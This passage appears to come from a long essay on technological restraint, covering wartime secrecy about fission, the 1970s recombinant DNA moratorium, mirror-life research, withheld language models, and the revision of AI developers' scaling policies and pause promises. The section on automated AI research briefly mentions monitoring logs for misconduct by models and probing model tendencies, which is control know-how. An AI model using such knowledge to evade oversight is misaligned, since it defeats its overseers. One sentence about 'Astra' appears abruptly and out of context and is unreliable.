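American physicists published freely for about another year. The government's uranium committee declined to impose secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactors. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step towards making plutonium,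 and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

The same month, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a way to make censorship work. As a member of a National Research Council committee, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before they printed them. His own committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones privately, promising to publish them later under their original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything American journals printed about fission. The scheme closely resembled the one that had failed in 1939, but Breit had an official position and the German army was overrunning France. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

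The most important withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Carbon works as a moderator only if it absorbs almost no neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it extremely small. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, sided with Szilard. German physicists made their own measurements later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water but never obtained enough.

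The effect of the secrecy is uncertain. Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Mark Walker, a historian of the German programme, found that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced the German error to impurities in 1941, but that army officials then judged sufficiently pure graphite too expensive. Germany also gave its project far fewer industrial resources than the Americans gave theirs. Publishing the number would therefore have removed only one of several obstacles.

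Secrecy also had drawbacks. British reactor scientists, following French colleagues who had escaped to England, also thought carbon was a poor choice of moderator. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to build one.

The physicists kept a result from an enemy, but they never gave up the capability and hurried to use the result themselves. Fermi's group used its measurement to build the first reactor, out of graphite, in Chicago in December 1942. OpenAI similarly used Astra in its own research before releasing it.

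### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists in the 1970s went further and stopped doing some experiments. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes. Berg's laboratory joined DNA from the virus and the bacterium in a test tube but did not put the result into bacteria.

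By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown that bacteria would copy foreign DNA, using a technique that many laboratories could adopt. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks. On 26 July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists also advised caution, but not a halt, in inserting ordinary animal DNA.

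The letter had no legal force, but no one is known to have breached it. The halt lasted seven months, until about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants still ruled out work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with large volumes of bacteria that might make harmful products.

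Some scientists had to wait longer than seven months because the first of the weakened strains was not ready until 1976. On 23 June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles. These set four levels of laboratory containment and banned six classes of experiment. They bound scientists with NIH money but not private companies. Some local politicians wanted stricter limits, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments there for about half a year.

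NIH loosened the limits as evidence came in. Its scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, in a laboratory with the strictest containment, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus did. NIH had already relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and it kept relaxing them over the following years until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

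Watson came to regret the whole effort. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism* (2026), recalls Watson's complaint that biologists were putting off research because of dangers that nobody knew or could measure. Later evidence supports Watson about the risk, but nobody had it in 1974, and finding out how to proceed was worth a delay of only seven months.

The guidelines did more lasting harm to the scientists they covered. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to go to a high-security laboratory in England to do the experiment, which failed. Genentech succeeded the same year. The company was privately funded, and the restrictions on human DNA did not cover its insulin genes because it had made them chemically.

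### Mirror life, since 2024

Many molecules in living things have a handedness. Like a left glove, they cannot be turned to match their mirror image. All known life builds DNA from right-handed parts and proteins almost entirely from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the mirror images of these molecules. In theory it would work as well as its natural twin, but immune systems, the viruses that infect bacteria, and most antibiotics depend on the shapes of molecules and might have little effect on it. It could not digest most natural food, but according to Zadeh, scientists who study the risk think it could live on nutrients without handedness, such as glycerol, and would multiply slowly with little to stop it.

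In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million over four years to a project to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was among the scientists involved (UC San Diego, *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*). Public funders in China and Europe supported related research. Adamala told Zimmer (2024), who broke the story in *The New York Times*, that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". Mirror cells might also have had medical uses, since mirror proteins last longer in the body and a mirror cell could make larger ones.

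Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his worries about mirror cells to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. Specialists in immunology and ecology joined the discussion, and scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells changed their minds. By 2024 they included many participants in a 2019 workshop on mirror cells, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Adamala says her own views changed very gradually.

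On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. Their main recommendation, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), was that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They asked funders not to support such work but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. Some of the 38 had once hoped to help create mirror life, among them Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

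These researchers gave up a distant goal. Nobody had shown that a mirror cell could work, and most experts thought one was 10 to 30 years away. The commercial loss also looked small. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement by the J. Craig Venter Institute, where one of the main authors works, describes interest in mirror bacteria as academic and argues that chemists can already make the mirror molecules medicine needs. By giving up the goal, the researchers hoped to prevent a disaster that would probably be irreversible.

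Funders followed within about a year. In November 2025, Renaissance Philanthropy publicly refused to support research towards mirror organisms. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several other American funders had confirmed similar positions, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium. *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for an international forum to agree on red lines.

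On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) set the firmest rule so far when it barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't forbid privately funded work, but universities and companies that receive federal research money must report such work if it falls in the banned category. The policy also excludes most research done purely on computers. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to add the terms to their grants and contracts.

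The ban covers the final organism, but scientists disagree about which earlier steps to forgo. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for assembling proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also remove a major obstacle to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has worked towards a mirror ribosome for a decade. He wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away, and he warns against hasty bans. John Glass, a biologist at the Venter Institute, told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would change the estimate of 10 to 30 years.

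In 2026 a team at Adamala's university reported an artificial cell, made from non-living chemicals, that copied its genome and divided for a few generations. The cell used ordinary molecules, but learning to build one like it will teach researchers more about how to build a mirror cell. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says, citing Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that AI could speed up progress toward mirror life. Scientists met in Singapore at the end of September to work on recommendations, but there is no binding global ban on mirror life.

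Some biologists doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas argues that a mirror organism would do badly because it couldn't eat the food around it and would face well-adapted competitors. He also thinks that banning research so far in advance could block discoveries nobody can foresee, as a ban on the transistor would have done. Ireland reports that computer simulations support the claim about antibiotics, but that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, thinks a laboratory could test the immune question without making anything dangerous. Such tests could replace guesses about the risk with measurements, as happened with recombinant DNA in 1979.

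### What made restraint hold

The research group AI Impacts studies this kind of restraint more generally in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It collects case studies in which someone could have expected to gain a good deal from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would not directly affect them. The aim is to learn when such concerns can outweigh large, concrete incentives. For each case, a researcher therefore has to show that the technology was worth pursuing, that someone held back, and that concern for others was the reason.

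Each of these is hard to establish for something that never happened. Airships disappeared after famous accidents, but aeroplanes were also faster, so the accidents may not be the main reason. Many countries hesitated to test Covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, but the restraint was incomplete, since Britain began infecting volunteers for Covid research in 2021. A list of successes also cannot show on its own what causes success, because the same conditions may have been present where restraint failed. Anyone who studied only Breit's committee might conclude that physicists readily accept censorship. As with AI companies, decisions made in private are mostly missing from the list.

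Mirror life doesn't quite fit the project's definition, because people who believe it is dangerous have a selfish reason to stop. A mirror bacterium could kill the people who made it. Similarly, in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the winner gains nothing if there is a disaster. Sceptics such as Ellington don't have this reason to stop, so much of the campaign against mirror life has consisted of asking other scientists to find mistakes in the technical report.

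Restraint is easier when few groups have to agree, but in 1939 Joliot's refusal defeated the plan even though only two groups were doing the crucial experiments. Breit succeeded because he could reach almost every American physicist through a handful of journals. NIH had similar influence over academic biologists through its grants. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that funders and publishers are also the people to persuade about mirror life, because scientists' careers depend on them. She added that this would stop only "legitimate progress". No single funder controls mirror biology, which has received public money in America, China and Europe.

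Restraint also depends on people noticing violations. An editor can see a paper that breaks a publication ban, but an experiment can go unnoticed for years. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld funding from certain experiments that could make viruses such as influenza more dangerous. Lentzos recalls that a series of papers appeared as soon as NIH lifted the ban, as if work had continued in the background. Some of that work may have been legitimate, since NIH had exempted certain projects. Mirror life would be harder to pursue in secret today because it would take a great deal of money and at least a decade, but each advance in the underlying techniques makes it cheaper. Several scientists who co-wrote the *Science* warning argued in Think Global Health that self-restraint by scientists would not be enough without lasting government policy.

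Research is easier to hold back when it promises little profit. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has published the argument that AI and nuclear technology combine massive risks with potentially massive benefits, whereas the foreseeable benefits of mirror life are minor. In that respect AI is more like recombinant DNA, which promised new drugs and a new industry. Biologists halted their most worrying experiments with it for seven months and then let most of them resume under safety rules.

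## Language models and methods kept back, 2018 to 2024

Up to 2024, AI developers mostly held back a text generator, several chatbots and some unpublished research that they already had, whereas the biologists who stopped work in 1974 put off experiments that nobody had done. Few of the developers' decisions were therefore capability restraint in the strict sense, but they tested whether a company would give up attention, customers or credit for safety, and what it would do once a rival went ahead.

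### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses. Its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists those uses, including fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media.

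OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. The first version, released in February, had 124 million parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a neural network. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November. OpenAI hoped the delay would give it time to test for bias, researchers time to prepare for misuse and society time to adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

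OpenAI used the time to gather evidence. Its partners found that readers could consider GPT-2's output as credible as *New York Times* articles and that the text was very hard to detect as machine-written, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter's summary of the findings. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. Releasing the full model therefore added little to what a propagandist could already download. OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released by August, and only minimal evidence of misuse by November.

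Others built equivalents while OpenAI waited. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced GROVER, a model in the style of GPT-2, and at first they also withheld the large versions. OpenAI noted in its six-month review that Hugging Face had declined to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI knew of five groups that had reproduced the full model. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its original schedule mainly to give the field a test case.

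Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the risk deserved debate but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up (EFF). Others accused the company of seeking publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses that accusation but also describes his shock at the unicorn story. A few years earlier, he had struggled to find one plausible sentence in his own models' output. Some critics pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replies that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

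The critics were mostly right about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI found no misuse of it, though this is limited evidence because text that is hard to detect is also hard to trace to a model. But even much stronger models proved less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared. In May 2024 the company reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its later models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. Nobody had that evidence in 2019, and a nine-month delay to collect some was reasonable.

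The delay did not slow OpenAI's research, and it did the company little harm because OpenAI had no product to sell. OpenAI went on to train GPT-3, which it announced in 2020. Anthropic's founders, who had led the work, later estimated that most of the improvement over GPT-2 came from using about 250 times as much computation. OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters and instead sold access to the model, which let it block abusive users and earn revenue.

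In a staged release, the company chooses who gets early access, so outside testers may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose instead. Staged release also depends on good security. Stability AI began to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

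### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a conversational model with 2.6 billion parameters, and said they would not release a public demonstration yet because of unsolved safety and bias problems. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and enlarged it to 137 billion parameters. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the engineers behind these models, wanted them released to the public. They left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of people try LaMDA in a few narrow settings.

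OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether they had missed an opportunity. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They also said that Google's models were just as capable as OpenAI's. The worry, Gizmodo explained, was that a chatbot that spread hateful or false statements could damage trust in Google's other products, while a start-up had little to lose.

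Google also had a commercial reason to wait, although neither executive mentioned advertising. Search advertising brought in about 57% of the 2022 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and each answer costs more to produce.

The policy changed within weeks. Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022 and announced a chatbot named Bard on 6 February 2023. Bard's first demonstration included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. At another company meeting in early March, employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead about their plans after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demonstration. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT appeared and more than three years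 after Meena.

Bard's mistake showed that Google's engineers had not found a way to stop chatbots making things up in those 111 days. Safety can therefore explain some of the earlier testing and caution, but it can't have been the deciding reason Google held its chatbot back. Reputation fits the timing better. Releasing an unreliable chatbot before ChatGPT could have hurt Google's reputation, but afterwards people were used to such mistakes and Google risked looking slow instead. The business motive also reversed, because a rival's chatbot now threatened Google's search business whether or not Google released its own.

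These motives overlap. Racist or false answers would have harmed users as well as the company, so a cautious manager could oppose a launch on both grounds. Google also kept improving the models and using language models inside its existing products throughout.

### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. Anthropic began offering Claude to others once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller.

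That statement came more than three months after ChatGPT's release, when having been first would make the company look good, but earlier evidence supports part of it. In April 2022, Anthropic's researchers published a paper about training a helpful and harmless assistant, a conversational model with 52 billion parameters, so the company had a working chatbot by then. The paper doesn't show why Anthropic kept the chatbot private. The main evidence for that is what its leaders said later.

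According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*, Anthropic decided in the summer of 2022 to hold back its chatbot. The company had about 50 employees at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid setting off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He thought he had probably been right but called the matter "not totally clear-cut". A company of that size would have struggled to serve millions of users, so a launch in 2022 might have been much smaller than ChatGPT's.

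Anthropic's delay did not prevent the race, and Claude's existence may have hastened it. OpenAI had been considering a March 2023 launch for its own assistant, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to release a competing product as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. This account comes from four people familiar with the events, cited in a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah.

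If that account is right, the effect of Anthropic's decision depends on what it is compared with. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the race would probably have started then, so holding it back delayed the race by about three months. Amodei's estimate in 2026 was "a few months", according to NDTV. But if Anthropic had never trained Claude, there would have been no rumour, and OpenAI might have waited until March. A company that trains a model and withholds it can still put pressure on competitors, which it would avoid by not building the model.

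Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath in 2026 that the company had probably "ceded the lead on consumer AI". Claude became generally available on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. Reuters reported that Anthropic then took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, until a coding tool for business customers put it ahead in late 2025.

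The delay also benefited Anthropic. Perrigo reports that many people concerned about AI safety took it as proof that the company would put safety before money. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that treated it as a costly and therefore credible signal. Such a reputation helps to attract staff, and some early investors were also concerned about AI safety. The motive may still have been sincere, but the net cost of the delay was less than the billions Anthropic lost.

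### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

The delay encouraged a belief that Anthropic would never release a model clearly better than its competitors' best. On 4 March 2024 the company launched Claude 3 and announced that it set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, but others replied that it had never made one.

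Most of the evidence for a promise comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said that Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalled a long talk with Amodei in October 2022, from which he similarly understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to go first. One of Anthropic's founders also said on a 2022 podcast that the company shouldn't race ahead, build far larger models than other organisations or stir up excitement about them.

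But nobody has produced a public document in which Anthropic promised this. One employee said that before joining he had never understood the company to rule out advancing the state of the art, and remembered a looser strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models. Others pointed to a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Branwen saw no contradiction, because a company can train the best model without selling it. Some critics thought it far-fetched that investors would put billions into a company that intended to sell only the second-best product.

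It was also unclear whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. Anthropic compared it in a table with the original GPT-4 from a year before, and acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version had scored higher. One commenter collected the published results and found that the newer GPT-4 scored higher on every benchmark both models had taken. The newer GPT-4 also solved more word puzzles in an independent test, scoring 31.0 to Claude 3's 27.3. Claude 3 did better than the original GPT-4 on a set of very hard science questions, but the newer version had no published score for them. Another commenter first argued that Claude 3 was no real advance, then used it for a day and decided that it was a small advance, especially in programming.

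When asked later, Anthropic said that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. By then it had published a scaling policy, which made its progress depend on its own safeguards and set no limit based on what competitors had released.

Two people independently recalled the same understanding, so Amodei probably said something close to it in 2022. Outsiders cannot establish whether he meant it as a promise or as a description of current strategy. Either way, Anthropic let people who had given it money or goodwill keep believing in a limit that it did not consider binding. An unwritten limit can also lapse without announcement, and outsiders learned about this one only when a product appeared to exceed it.

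Some people defended the launch on its merits. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that if OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment, while several comparable products would split the money and lower everyone's expected profits. This might slow the leader, but it also keeps more companies in the race, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, additional teams usually make a disaster more likely. The argument also assumes that total investment is fixed, but it grew enormously in the following years.

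### Research that developers did not publish

A developer can also keep a method secret. The strictest rule of the period came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which most of its results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them (MIRI, 2018). Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme response yet to worries about openness.

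MIRI was trying to understand how anyone could aim a very capable AI at a chosen goal. It hoped to find new foundations for machine learning that would be easier to understand than today's neural networks, but couldn't predict whether such insights would also make AI more capable. MIRI said its work might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation. That makes computation more reliable but no faster, so publishing work of that kind would be harmless. Or the work might be like probability theory, which helped researchers invent methods for recognising a cat in a photograph, though it can't do this by itself.

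MIRI had other reasons for the policy besides fear of leaks. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided promising thoughts when they might have to publish the results, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. They also wanted to avoid spending time explaining half-formed ideas. MIRI expected to lose feedback, collaborators, donors and recruits, and to bear most of these losses in full. Recruitment held up at first. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff and forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

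In December 2020 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that the new research directions had largely failed, and by 2024 the institute had turned mainly to policy and public communication. MIRI therefore probably gave up little capability, since it never had a method that worked well enough to use. Outsiders can't check whether its unpublished results would have been useful to AI companies.

Anthropic adopted a narrower rule. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company says it generally doesn't publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI. It does publish work on making models helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary is blurred, because some of that safety work is also commercially valuable. Its founders knew from experience that publishing research could speed up the field. While at OpenAI, several of them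 had published scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computation and data. This work gave developers a reason to spend more on both.

Keeping a method secret slows competitors but leaves the developer free to use it. If a company finds a technique that doubles effective compute and tells nobody, its own models improve immediately, while its rivals may need months to catch up. The company could spend the extra time on safety or use the technique to build an even stronger model.

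For the same reason, a company that cares only about profit would keep the same secrets. Google had long withheld its chatbots but published the methods behind them, including the transformer, the 2017 network design that GPT-2 and ChatGPT use. In February 2023 Dean told staff to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* quotes an employee's explanation: "OpenAI was beating us at our own game." Google's rule was commercial, since it allowed publication as soon as the company had profited from an idea. A safety rule would allow publication only if the method were safe for anyone to use, and a product launch wouldn't show that.

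When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how much computation was used to train it, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but that he expected this to change.

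## Written promises to pause, and how they were revised

When critics accused Anthropic in 2024 of breaking an unwritten promise to stay behind the frontier, employees replied that people should hold the company to its written promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One critic recalled hearing this more than a dozen times. In a scaling policy, a developer publishes the safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more capable models. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By 2025, METR counted 12 companies with such policies.

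These policies all work in roughly the same way. The developer defines a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for that ability. It lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, and states what it will do if a model gets there before the safeguards are ready. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can all accept such a rule, because it requires little of the developer until a model comes near the threshold. If the developer may continue without the safeguards, the policy helps it assess the danger but does not restrain it.

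### Automated AI research, from threshold to consequence

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because recursive self-improvement could make every other danger arrive sooner. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to reach it. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company might see, or expect, "dramatic acceleration", meaning that capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

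Anthropic gives the example of a developer whose computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. Earlier versions of the policy used a fixed baseline, the average growth between 2018 and 2024, which Anthropic put at about 35-fold a year. That set the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. The newer baseline fits the company's own circumstances better, but outsiders can't check it without the company's data.

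The current rule compares progress with two baselines. One is the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. The other is the pace it would expect now without that help. Suppose research has become harder, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but AI restores it. Progress is then twice the second baseline but only equal to the first, so Anthropic has not reached the threshold. The company settled this point in July 2026, reasoning that such a trend might continue steadily without accelerating.

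No single test can show whether this threshold has been reached. Anthropic has to fit a trend to its models' scores and then judge how much of any speed-up came from AI and how much from extra staff or chips. By the time the scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is already finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the word "expect" matters because a company that waits for the scores makes its safety decision too late. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a score.

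Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for misconduct by people or models. It also plans to test its models' tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings, and to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its own filters. Anthropic also sets out a much more demanding standard that it thinks the whole industry should meet. Developers should be able to argue strongly that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing a model, and that none of their own employees could either, including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard alone.

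Version 3.4 does not automatically stop training if safeguards are missing. Anthropic must explain in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, it needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

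In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set the highest level for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or progress about five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI was to halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is much lower, at a doubling of the pace of progress, but reaching it mainly leads to more monitoring and reporting.

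### What the companies promised about stopping

Anthropic's first policy grouped models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the containment levels of biological laboratories. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition.

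On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies made a similar promise together. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise makes no exception for cases where a rival goes ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

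Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with a promise about their own models and later added a condition about other developers.

| Developer | Early promise | Later condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | October 2024: may require weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model if its risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones |
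| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions | February 2025: adopting the safeguards "may depend on" whether others do |

OpenAI's clause was the most carefully limited. The company would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It could then relax its own requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Even if every developer kept to this rule, a single reckless company could lower standards throughout the industry, because the others could relax their safeguards until they were only slightly more protective than that company.

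Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection. The main text promised to pause, but a footnote reserved Anthropic's right to lower its safeguards because of a rival. If Anthropic used this exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic had already reserved this right for 16 months before the change in 2026, which was therefore less sudden than it appeared.

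### Version 3 and the condition of a lead

The old policy set required safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked them. Anthropic replaced that policy with Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, call the new version the most significant update so far. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent.

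Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It also says that it cannot specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as well.

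Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is close to having such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

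In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, a leader who can see its rivals takes as much care as its lead allows, even without a promise. The promise about a lead closely matches that behavior. The other promise resembles the stag hunt, in which each side does best by copying the other. Both promises mostly describe what a developer worried about catastrophe would do anyway. Putting them in writing can still help, because rivals who know that Anthropic will match their precautions have less reason to fear being the only careful company.

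Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. One requires Anthropic to have a secure lead, and the promise to match other companies lapses if even one of them lacks a good safety case. Anthropic says it changed the policy to prepare for this situation. In April 2026 it clarified that it might still pause in circumstances the two promises don't cover. Version 3.4 says it "would strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders can't tell in advance whether it would.

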